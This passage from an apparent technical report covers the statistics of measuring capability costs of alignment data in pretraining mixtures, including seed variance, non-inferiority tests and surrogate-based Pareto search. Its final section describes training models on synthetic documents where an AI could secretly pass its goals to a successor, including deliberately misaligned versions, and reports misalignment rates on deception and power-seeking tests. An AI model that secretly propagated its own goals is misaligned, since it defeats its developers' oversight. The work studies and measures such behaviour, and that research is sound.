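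Fine-tuning can be less stable than pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run moved scores by about twice the sampling error. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests AI agents that train language models, reports standard deviations over three seeds for a 4-billion-parameter model. Most are between one and three points, but one in mathematics is 5.6 and one in code is 6.9.

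Training runs occasionally go badly wrong. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low scores. Tice and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training is stable across seeds, which fairly describes the other 48 runs. If a run like those two falls in one arm of a comparison, its low scores could be mistaken for an alignment tax. The problem will often show in the loss curve, and developers should set their rule for discarding runs before they see the scores.

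Developers who can do only one training run can estimate the noise in its benchmark scores from the last checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models and found that variation between checkpoints predicts which benchmarks vary most between seeds. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints removes some of this noise, but not the effect of a lucky or unlucky initialisation.

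Error bars can also leave out the variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues' error bars on misalignment show only how results vary across eight wordings of the prompt, not how much a second training run would differ. This hardly matters for misalignment when the effect is tens of points, but a drop in capability of one or two points could be entirely due to the random seed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

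Let σ be the standard deviation of the average score between runs of the same recipe, and δ the loss a developer wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, the number of runs per arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If we assume σ is 0.7 points, detecting a one-point loss takes about eight runs per arm (2 × 7.84 × 0.49 = 7.7). A *t*-test takes nine because σ has to be estimated from the same runs.

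Standard deviations measured across pretraining runs are mostly below 0.7. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.25. If the 13 benchmarks in Madaan and colleagues' study varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.24. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two web corpora, with five runs of a 400-million-parameter model on each, and reports standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.36. Those runs were enough to establish a difference of 1.2 points between the corpora.

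These estimates are rough because, with three runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.25 points is compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 1.6. Pooling the ten *ReScraper* runs lowers the upper limit to about 0.7, so the assumed figure is cautious but plausible for a base model. It may be too low after fine-tuning, since the average of the five domains in *ParetoRSI-Gym* would have a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.5 points if the domains varied independently.

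| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect a 1-point loss | Runs per arm to detect a 0.5-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (3-billion-parameter base model) | 3 | 6 |
| 0.4 (400-million-parameter base model) | 4 | 12 |
| 0.7 (assumed) | 9 | 32 |
| 1.4 (fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model) | 32 | 125 |

Nine runs per arm would take about 360,000 H100-hours at the scale of Tice and colleagues' experiment, and about 14,000 GH200-hours at the smaller of Minder and colleagues' two scales (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens). With one run per arm and a σ of 0.7 known from elsewhere, an experiment could detect only a loss of about 2.8 points or more with 80% power.

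Repeating post-training is a cheap way to reduce the noise it adds. If a developer pretrains *n* models per arm and post-trains each *m* times, the variance of the arm's mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{post}}^2}{nm}.$$

With σ<sub>pre</sub> at 0.4 and σ<sub>post</sub> at 1.4, post-training each model eight times instead of once cuts the number of pretraining runs needed to detect a one-point loss from about 35 per arm to eight. But more post-training doesn't reduce the first term, which comes from pretraining, so twenty fine-tuned copies of one base model still count as a single pretraining run. Using the same initial parameters and document order in both arms may also help, to the extent that it makes the random variation in paired runs positively correlated.

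### Showing that a cost is small

Papers often report that a safety measure made no significant difference to capability, but this doesn't show that capability was unaffected, as readers assume. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points and each arm has three runs, a real one-point loss will reach significance only about a quarter of the time. This rewards weak experiments, because developers who do fewer runs are less likely to detect a loss.

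A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin Δ, the largest loss they would accept, and then assumes that the true loss is at least that large until the data show otherwise. With an observed mean loss *d* and a standard deviation *s* between runs, the alignment mixture passes if

$$d + t_{0.95}\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} < \Delta,$$

where *t*<sub>0.95</sub> is the 95th percentile of the *t* distribution with 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The left side is an upper confidence limit on the loss. With eight runs per arm, *s* at 0.7 and a margin of one point, the possible results include these:

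| Observed loss | Ordinary significance test | Upper limit on the loss | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | No significant difference | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 0.5 points | No significant difference | 1.1 points | Not shown |
| 0.9 points | Significant loss | 1.5 points | Not shown |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for observed losses of 0.2 and 0.5 points, although only the smaller one rules out a true loss of one point. With 50 runs per arm, an observed loss of 0.4 points would be statistically significant but still acceptable by the developer's own standard, because the upper limit on the loss would be about 0.6 points.

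If the true loss is zero, about seven runs per arm give an 80% chance of passing at a one-point margin. If the true loss is half a point, about 25 runs per arm are needed for the same chance. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because afterward it is easy to pick one that the result satisfies. The margin should also be consistent with the developer's other decisions. For example, a developer who would change web corpora to gain one point should not call a two-point loss negligible.

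Mathematics and code need their own margins, probably wider than the margin for the average because their scores are noisier. Requiring the mixture to pass every margin does not raise the risk of wrongly approving it, but it takes more runs. Searching many benchmarks for a significant loss does raise the risk of a false alarm. If the mixture has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

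A data mixture can pass a non-inferiority test simply because the benchmarks are too insensitive to detect a loss. Madaan and colleagues' models scored at chance on letter-format MMLU, so almost any change to their training data would have passed a non-inferiority test on that benchmark. A simple safeguard is to also score a deliberately weakened model, such as one trained on half the tokens. If the benchmarks can't distinguish that model from the baseline, a pass is very weak evidence that the alignment mixture preserves capability.

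## Estimating the Pareto frontier from a limited number of runs

Distinguishing one alignment mixture from a baseline can take nine training runs per arm. A developer who wants to map the whole frontier has many mixtures to compare, because the alignment share could be 0.5%, 1% or 2%, and the developer could cut any of several other sources to make room for it. Full-size runs for every combination would cost far too much, so developers train models at only a few points on the frontier and estimate the rest.

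They do this with proxy models and surrogates. A proxy model is a small language model that a developer trains to learn about a mixture cheaply. A surrogate is a fitted function that predicts a score from the mixture weights, even for a mixture that no model has trained on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of mixtures that covers the options.
2. Train a proxy model on each one, and measure its capability and safety.
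3. Fit one surrogate per objective to the results.
4. Search the surrogates for mixtures that no other mixture dominates.
5. Train a few of those mixtures at the target size, next to the baseline.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) optimized data mixtures for performance alone. It trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict performance from the mixture, and trained a much larger model on the mixture with the best prediction. To include safety, a developer can also score the small models on safety tests and fit a second regression to those scores. Fitting the two scores separately is better than combining them first, because the developer can later change how much weight safety gets and search again without refitting.

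### Choosing the mixtures and training the proxies

Replacing 1% of the tokens changes a small model's scores too little to measure, so the runs should include alignment shares well above any the developer would use. A run at 8% or 16% shows the direction and rough size of the effect, and the surrogate can then be used to estimate the effect at 1%. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) spaced their mixtures by repeatedly halving each source's share, starting from the most it could supply. For alignment data, that might give 16%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, plus a baseline at zero. To save money, they trained 40 mixtures at only the smallest size, 70 million parameters, then trained larger proxies on just the 20 mixtures that best predicted the results of all 40.

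Another option is to sample mixtures at random around the current one. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search system, AutoMixer, that does this with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to one. This method tests only a narrow range of shares for a small source. Suppose the average mixture is 76% web pages and 1% alignment data, and the distribution's concentration parameter is 100 (higher values keep the samples closer to the average). The web share then has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, while 95% of the mixtures have less than 3% alignment data. Most of the differences in score would probably come from the web pages. Setting the alignment share on a grid and randomising the other weights is safer.

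The number of proxy runs needed depends on how many weights vary. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that regression methods usually need 30 to 500. If only the alignment share changes and the other sources keep their relative proportions, the frontier is a single curve, and testing six or seven values of that share may be enough.

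Proxy runs will understate the safety gain from alignment data if that gain depends on the number of alignment documents in training rather than their share of the mixture. At a 1% share, a proxy trained on 5 billion tokens gets 50 million alignment tokens, while a full run of 500 billion gets 5 billion. Training a few proxies on the same mixtures for more tokens would show whether the number or the share matters more.

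### The data mixing law

Loss is the easiest objective to predict. Ye and colleagues first trained small models on web pages and code in five proportions. They subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, and the logarithm of what remained fell on a straight line against that source's share. They then trained on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of them, and tested the formulas on the other eight. The one they chose is

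$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\!\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big).$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on held-out text from domain *i*, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the mixture weight of source *j*. The constants *c<sub>i</sub>*, *k<sub>i</sub>* and *t<sub>ij</sub>* are fitted. Changing the mixture cannot bring the loss below *c<sub>i</sub>*. A lower *t<sub>ij</sub>* means that source *j* reduces the loss on domain *i* more.

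Strictly, only differences between coefficients are meaningful. Because the weights sum to one, adding the same number to every *t<sub>ij</sub>* and rescaling *k<sub>i</sub>* to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Ye and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient as a sign that the source helps, but this change can flip a coefficient's sign.

Those differences are what a developer needs to price alignment data. Suppose a small amount of weight δ moves from source *j* to the alignment data, which has the index *a*. The exponent changes by δ(*t<sub>ia</sub>* − *t<sub>ij</sub>*), so the loss changes by

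$$\Delta L_i = (L_i - c_i)\left[e^{\delta (t_{ia} - t_{ij})} - 1\right],$$

and the marginal cost to domain *i* is

$$\frac{dL_i}{d\delta}\bigg|_{\delta=0} = (L_i - c_i)\,(t_{ia} - t_{ij}).$$

The first factor is the part of the loss that the mixture can still influence. The second compares how well the model learns domain *i* from each of the two sources. The loss rises if alignment data is worse than source *j* for learning domain *i*, and falls if it is better.

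In an invented example, the loss on mathematical text is 1.6 nats, of which 1.0 is irreducible, and the coefficients for that domain are −3.0 for mathematics, −0.5 for web pages and −0.3 for alignment data. Moving one percentage point of the mixture from web pages to alignment data raises the loss on mathematics by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0012 nats. Moving it from mathematics instead raises the loss by 0.6 × 2.7 × 0.01 = 0.016 nats, more than thirteen times as much. The developer has to repeat this calculation for every domain, because cutting web pages will raise the loss on web text more than the loss on mathematics.

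Under proportional replacement, the weighted average of *t<sub>ij</sub>* over the ordinary sources replaces *t<sub>ij</sub>*. The result corresponds to (1 − *s*)*bB*/*D<sup>b</sup>* in the displacement formula, where *s* is the value of an alignment token as ordinary text. The mixing law therefore gives a separate estimate of *s* for each domain.

The fitted exponential is not precise enough to measure directly how much a 1% share raises the loss. On the eight mixtures that Ye and colleagues held out, the average error was 0.037 nats for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Their models trained on 30 billion tokens, and at that scale, the scaling laws predict that replacing 1% of the tokens raises the loss by about 0.001 nats. An estimate at 1% therefore has to come from the slope across much larger shares, and it depends on the assumption that the exponential shape holds down to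 1%.

The law also applies to only one model size and one token budget at a time. Ye and colleagues extend it by extrapolating each mixture's loss to more training steps, then to larger models, and then fitting the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. They used proxy models of 70 to 410 million parameters to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. That model reached the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the training steps the default mixture took.

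Other laws include model size in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from parameters, tokens and mixture weights together, and uses fits from models below 1 billion parameters to choose a mixture for a model with 8 billion. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also includes model size, on the grounds that extending the exponential law to larger models takes additional training runs. The exponential form may not be the most accurate either. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), an extended linear regression found better mixtures than the exponential law, RegMix and two other methods in all four settings tested. The derivation above applies to any smooth surrogate. The marginal cost is the surrogate's slope in the direction that raises the alignment share and lowers the share of the source it replaces.

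Safety scores need a separate surrogate because there is no reason to expect a misalignment rate to follow a law for loss. When only the weight of alignment data changes, a natural first guess is that the safety score rises quickly and then levels off.

### A worked frontier

Suppose a developer trains one proxy at each of six alignment shares, with proportional replacement, and gets these invented scores:

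| Alignment share | 0% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 49.0 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| Safety | 55 | 70 | 78 | 88 | 91 | 92 |

The 0.25% mixture dominates the baseline because it does better on both scores. From 0.25% onwards, each increase in the share lowers capability and raises safety, so the five mixtures other than the baseline form the measured frontier.

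Suppose that capability scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.0. The first four capability scores lie within 0.5 points of each other, while four runs of the same recipe would typically spread over 1.4 points, so these scores can't be used to rank the four mixtures on capability. The 0.25% mixture's lead of 0.2 points over the baseline is very weak evidence of a real difference, because a lead at least that large would appear 42% of the time if the two were equally capable. The 1.5-point drop at 2% is suggestive, and only the 4.0-point drop at 4% is clear. The safety gains up to 1% are much larger and probably real, although safety scores are also noisy.

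Surrogate models use all six runs at once. A straight line fitted to the capability scores falls by 1.05 points for each percentage point of alignment data, with a standard error of about 0.2, and lies within 0.4 points of every score. The safety scores lie within about a point of the curve 92 − 37*e*<sup>−2*x*</sup>, where *x* is the alignment share in percent. On the capability line, the 0.25% mixture scores about a quarter of a point below the baseline, so the baseline returns to the frontier.

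The line also predicts a loss of about one point at a 1% share, although the 1% model lost only 0.3. That estimate comes mostly from the run at 4%. These six runs can't rule out that capability is flat up to 1% and then falls, in which case the line overstates the loss at small shares. More runs between 1% and 4% would test the shape of the curve better than repeating the runs at small shares.

### Weighted sums

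The simplest search adds the objectives up. Let λ be the number of safety points that the developer would give up for one point of capability. The search then picks the mixture with the highest value of

$$\lambda \times \text{capability} + \text{safety}.$$

On the measured scores, it selects 4% when λ is below 0.4, 2% when λ is between 0.4 and 2.5, 1% when λ is between 2.5 and 36, and 0.25% when λ is higher. Because the range for 1% is so wide, people with quite different priorities would choose the same mixture.

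No value of λ selects the 0.5% mixture. It scores 8 points higher on safety than the 0.25% mixture but 0.4 points lower on capability, so it beats that mixture only if λ is below 20. It scores 10 points lower on safety than the 1% mixture but 0.1 points higher on capability, so it beats that one only if λ is above 100. On a chart, the 0.5% mixture lies below the straight line joining the other two, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line, even if the point is on the frontier.

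This dent is probably noise, since another 0.2 points of capability would remove it. On the two fitted curves, a weighted sum with a λ of about 26 does select 0.5%. But real frontiers can also have dents, for example if safety hardly improves until the model has seen some minimum number of alignment documents.

Weighted-Chebyshev scalarisation, a different way of combining the objectives, can find points in dents in the frontier. It multiplies each score's shortfall from a target by a weight and minimises the largest result. With targets of 50 for capability and 100 for safety and a weight of 20 on capability, the largest weighted shortfall is 30 at 0.25%, 24 at 0.5% and 26 at 1%, so this method selects 0.5%. In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) trace out the frontier by varying the list of weights, called a preference vector, and apply the method to weighting data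 for reward models and for aligning language models.

### A cap on capability loss

Many developers find it hard to say how many safety points a capability point is worth. They can instead reuse the non-inferiority margin Δ as a cap on capability loss, and maximise safety among the mixtures that stay within it:

$$\max_r \; \text{safety}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{capability}(r) \ge \text{capability}(\text{baseline}) - \Delta.$$

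The measured scores give 0.5% when Δ is 0.2 points, 1% when it is 0.5 points, and 2% when it is 1.5 points. The cap can select any mixture on the frontier, and it extends easily to several capabilities, since mathematics and code can each have their own floor.

The weakness of a hard limit is that small errors can change which mixtures it accepts. The 0.5% and 1% mixtures differ by 0.1 points of capability, far less than the noise, yet a cap of 0.2 points accepts one and rejects the other. Applying the cap to the surrogate makes the choice less arbitrary. On the fitted line, a cap of 0.5 points allows a share of 0.48%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of staying within the cap could use the upper end of the slope's confidence interval, about 1.4 points per percentage point, which allows 0.36%.

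Ye and colleagues used a cap of zero in a related problem. They continued training a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture of its original corpus and Python code. They fitted the exponential law to four mixtures and predicted the share of Python at which loss on the original corpus would finish at its starting value. A model trained at that share kept roughly the same loss on the original corpus and improved at Python. The same calculation should work for alignment data in midtraining, where the developer also wants to preserve an existing model's capabilities.

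### Hypervolume and Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation also chooses which proxies to train, whereas both methods so far only pick a mixture using existing surrogates. It fits a surrogate with uncertainty estimates, often a Gaussian process, uses it to choose the next mixture to try, and refits it after each result. *MixAtlas* (2026) uses this approach to search for midtraining mixtures for models that handle both images and text.

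A search with two objectives needs a single number to measure how good a whole frontier is, and the usual choice is the frontier's hypervolume. The developer first picks a reference point, a pair of scores poor enough to be worthless. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area covered by all score pairs that beat the reference point on both objectives and that some mixture on the frontier matches or beats on both.

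With the reference point at 44 for capability and 50 for safety, the area in the worked example is 200.9. Removing the 1% mixture would reduce it by 12.0, and removing the 0.5% mixture by only 0.8. The baseline contributes nothing because the 0.25% mixture dominates it. If the developer instead sets the capability reference at 48, the mixtures with 2% and 4% alignment data add no area, so the search has no basis for exploring near them.

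A new mixture is worth trying if it is likely to enlarge the area. Suppose the surrogates predict 48.2 for capability and 90 for safety at a share of 1.5%. If those predictions were exact, the area would grow by 1.4. If capability were instead equally likely to be 48.9 or 47.5, the first result would add 5.6 and the second nothing, an average of 2.8. Uncertainty therefore makes a mixture more worth testing, which directs the search towards parts of the frontier with little data.

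This average is the expected hypervolume improvement. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy published the version known as qNEHVI in 2021. The *q* stands for a batch of *q* mixtures that the search chooses together, so that their proxies can train in parallel. The *N* stands for noisy. Plain expected improvement treats the measured frontier as exact, so a lucky score of 49.2 would count as a fact that later mixtures have to beat. qNEHVI instead draws many plausible sets of true scores from the surrogates, both for the mixtures already tested and for the new candidates. For each draw it works out the frontier of the tested mixtures and how much area the new batch would add, and then it averages over the draws:

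$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\mathrm{HV}\big(P_f \cup \{f(x_1),\dots,f(x_q)\}\big) - \mathrm{HV}(P_f)\Big].$$

Here *f* is one draw of the true scores, *P<sub>f</sub>* is the frontier of the tested mixtures under that draw, HV is hypervolume, and *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>q</sub>* are the new mixtures.

If only the alignment share varies, a grid of six shares does nearly as well as Bayesian optimisation and is much simpler. Bayesian optimisation becomes worthwhile when several weights vary at once and a grid would need hundreds of proxies. It returns a set of good trade-offs, and the developer still has to pick one. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) use all three methods in sequence: they propose candidates with qNEHVI, keep the model with the best average score, and use floors on the other objectives to decide how to train each specialised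 model in the next round.

### Confirming at the target size

The mixture that scores best in a search usually looks better than it is, because a high score can come from a lucky run as well as a good mixture. If four mixtures are equally capable and the noise is 0.7 points, the highest score will overstate their capability by about 0.7 points on average. New runs of the chosen mixture remove this bias, as long as the developer doesn't pool them with the runs used to choose it.

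The new runs should be at the target size, because the best mixture for a small proxy may not be the best for a large model. Ye and colleagues note that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and token budget, and Xu and colleagues find only limited evidence that results transfer across scales. In the worked example, a sensible set would be the baseline, 0.5% and 1%. A developer who has also retuned the ordinary sources should add a simple mixture for comparison. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing mixing methods and found that none consistently beat plain stratified sampling.

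### Searches in use

Some developers already run searches like these. AutoMixer and the data-expert method of Belenki and colleagues choose pretraining mixtures. Mixture-Trained Merging and the search behind Thomson, a family of models from Thomson Reuters, choose post-training data.

| System | Stage | Models trained for the search | Objectives | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMixer | Pretraining | About 60 proxies of 0.5 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens each | Five groups of capabilities | Weighted sum with a penalty for leaving the old mixture |
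| Mixtures of data experts | Pretraining | 25 proxies of 280 million parameters, 5 billion tokens each | Loss on several validation sets | Lowest predicted average loss |
| Mixture-Trained Merging | Post-training | One branch per objective, merged in many proportions | Mathematics, code, instruction following | qNEHVI, then average score and floors |
| Thomson | Post-training | Runs of differing cost | Performance and robustness | Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation |

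Poolside divided its corpus into more than 50 groups and fitted a separate non-linear surrogate for each group of capabilities. It then tested the resulting mixture by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-designed mixture, scores rose in relative terms by 43% on the coding test HumanEval+, 41% on GSM8K, and 39% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test not used in the search. But scores fell by 6.8% on ARC-C, a science test that Poolside counts as commonsense, and by about 1% on three other commonsense tests.

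AutoMixer's weighted sum gave up some commonsense reasoning in return for code and mathematics, even though commonsense reasoning was one of its five objectives. It could do the same to safety if safety were added as a sixth term, so it would be better to set a minimum safety level. The design also uses only about 60 runs to estimate the effects of more than 50 groups, which leaves little data to average out noise. The effect of a single group with a 1% weight would be especially uncertain. Merging the ordinary sources into five or six groups would help.

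Belenki and colleagues get more out of each run by training one small "expert" model per source. To predict the loss for a mixture, they average the probabilities that the experts give to each token:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j r_j\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Once every expert's probabilities are stored, scoring another mixture takes only arithmetic. Adding the resulting estimates to a linear regression on the mixture weights raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses from 0.65 to 0.95. In models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, mixtures chosen this way also gave lower losses than those chosen by two earlier methods.

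The average of the experts' predictions cannot show interference between the alignment data and the other sources, because the experts never share parameters. It also can't show a large increase in loss from alignment data displacing other data. When the alignment expert has 1% of the weight, the average gives each token at least 99% of the probability that the other experts gave it, so the predicted loss rises by at most 0.01 nats. The regression can correct for both effects only if some of its proxies were trained on mixtures that contain alignment data.

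Merging makes a search cheaper still. Kim and colleagues fine-tune one branch of a model per objective from a common starting point, then combine the parameters:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The earlier MergeMix method showed that merging models with coefficients α gives roughly the same behavior as fine-tuning one model on a data mixture with the same weights. If so, researchers can test a new mixture by evaluating the corresponding merge, without training another model. The approximation fails when the models being merged, called branches, drift too far apart. As the weight on a branch trained only on code rose, the score on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from about 85 to below 50. Training each branch on a blend, such as 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other, kept both code and mathematics scores high across most merges.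 The full method alternates between merging and further training. It had the best average score of the merging methods compared and used 70–75% of the compute needed to train the single-subject branches in full.

Merging models is unlikely to work for whole pretraining runs, since Belenki and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of models trained from scratch can give nonsensical results. It may work for midtraining, where every branch starts from the same base model. A developer could train one branch with a high share of alignment data and another with none, then evaluate merges between them to get a quick, rough estimate of the frontier.

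Only one of these searches has an objective close to safety. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted open-weight Qwen models to legal, tax and news work. Part of their post-training uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, on data that includes mathematics, science, safety and several languages. They set the proportions by multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, which combines many approximate runs that use little compute with a few that use much more. They aimed to improve both performance and robustness.

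The larger finished model rose from its starting point of 51.5 to 97.3 on political neutrality, but fell from 66.7 to 60.3 on robustness and from 95.9 to 93.4 on adversarial testing. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and mathematics from 94.9 to 94.0. These changes reflect the whole training pipeline, including later reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of the mixture search. They do suggest that safety needs more than one surrogate, because the average of the three safety scores rose even though two of them fell.

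Neither of the two pretraining searches includes a safety objective. Adding one to a system like AutoMixer would take little extra compute at first, since most of the compute goes into training the proxies, and the same proxies can be tested for safety. Post-training is a harder problem because it can reverse a safety difference between base models, so each proxy would need at least a short round of it before its safety score could guide the choice of a pretraining mixture.

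## Adding documents about well-behaved AI: measured gains and costs

Tice and colleagues measured safety and capability on the same finished models, so their experiment is well suited to detecting an alignment tax from added documents. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an open web corpus. Midtraining used another 50 billion tokens: 25 billion from longer DCLM documents, 24 billion from ClimbMix, a higher-quality collection, and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions, which got the models used to the test format.

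Tice and colleagues added the alignment data to this ordinary text without replacing any of it. Other language models wrote the alignment data as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. In one document, an AI system has to design its own successor. It could secretly pass on its own goals, but it follows its developers' specification, and the text explains why. Tice and colleagues also generated documents in which the AI system makes the opposite choice. They estimate that generating all 11 billion synthetic tokens cost $4,000 to $8,000, compared with about $35,000 to train one model.

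They added the documents to the training of three models, at different stages. One model was trained on 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. The other two got only the 500 million, one during midtraining and the other in the short final stage described earlier.

### Misalignment before and after post-training

The table gives misalignment rates on scenarios with matching documents and scenarios without them. The last column gives the rates with the added system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

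| Documents added | Base model, matched | Base model, unmatched | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, matched, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 42% |
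| Misaligned, final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |

In the base models, documents added later in training had larger effects in both directions, even though the models that received them late saw less than a tenth as many. Misalignment fell almost as much on the unmatched scenarios as on the matched ones, so the models had learned more than the plots of particular stories, although the two sets of scenarios are closely related.

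Post-training lowered the baseline's misalignment rate but raised the rates of all three models trained on aligned documents. The model given those documents only during midtraining went from 6% to 24%. Tice and colleagues suspect the rates rose because the safety examples in their post-training deal with toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios are about deception and power-seeking. After post-training, the three models still chose the misaligned action 11 to 22 percentage points less often than the baseline.

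The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which never trained on these documents, had a rate of 15% on the same test, so longer or better ordinary training may provide some of the same benefit.

The gain also depends on the kind of document. Tice and colleagues ran two other experiments with fiction, one using public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion and the other using stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both lowered misalignment much less than the scenario documents did. This may be partly because many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main reason may be that the scenario documents closely resemble the test.

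The aligned documents did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. All four main models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The gains largely persisted after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions.

An earlier version of that last experiment gave the opposite result. In December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that harmless fine-tuning pushed some models back to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with more data, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The capability scores call for the same caution because they too come from single training runs.

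### The capability scores

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks, with these results in percent:

| Test | Baseline | Aligned, throughout | Aligned, midtraining only | Aligned, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
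| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (handling letters within words) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues report a loss of at most 4 points, but the rounded scores in the table give average losses of 4.6 points with documents throughout training, 2.1 with midtraining only and 1.9 with the final stage.

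When the documents were included throughout, ARC Easy and PIQA scores each fell by 11 points, together accounting for about two thirds of the drop in the average. GSM8K fell by five points, MMLU and CUTE by two each, and PopQA by one. IFEval did not change.

With late insertion, GSM8K scores rose slightly and ARC Easy scores lost only two points, but MMLU scores fell by six points in both models. Tice and colleagues' description of MMLU as largely consistent is fair for the model trained on the documents throughout, but not for these two.

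The biggest drops are too large to result from the choice of questions alone. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a six-point drop is more than 800 extra wrong answers. On PIQA, the gap between two models' scores has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs varied by only 0.4 points.

However, the low PIQA score seems more likely to reflect trouble with the answer format than lost knowledge. PIQA offers two options per question, so 55% is barely better than guessing. A model that answers 74% of school science questions correctly probably has more physical common sense than that score suggests. Trouble with the format could also explain the drop on MMLU, which the models took without any worked examples. Measuring the probability the models assign to the correct answers would help settle this, as would testing the base models, since the table covers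 only post-trained ones.

### Whether the documents caused the drop

Tice and colleagues' first explanation is that their web corpus had earlier been tuned for MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. At first sight the results fit this explanation. When the documents were included throughout training, scores fell by an average of seven points on these four benchmarks and one point on the other three.

But another of their models makes this explanation doubtful. To test the effect of removing text about AI, they filtered out 9.3% of the pretraining corpus by keyword and replaced it with repeats of other documents. That changes a tuned corpus far more than adding 1% of extra text does, yet the four tuned scores fell by less than one point on average.

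The second proposed explanation, a reshuffled document order, can apply only to the model trained on the documents throughout. The two models given the documents late started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint and still lost about two points.

Part of the measured drop in scores may be due to a baseline that scored high by chance. Its pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues, while Tice and colleagues pretrained the other four models from scratch. All four had lower averages than the baseline, including the filtered model, which had no added documents and scored 1.4 points lower. If the five pretraining runs differed only by chance, the reused checkpoint would still have the highest average one time in five.

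The models trained on misaligned documents are a useful control because those documents came from the same generators as the aligned ones, in the same formats and about the same quantity. Tice and colleagues also added the aligned documents to the filtered corpus, providing a second trial. The next table shows how the seven-test average changed. The first two columns of results show changes from the ordinary baseline, and the last shows the change from the filtered model. Rounding could shift each figure by a few tenths of a point.

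| When the documents were added | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Aligned documents, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | −4.6 | −3.3 | −1.1 |
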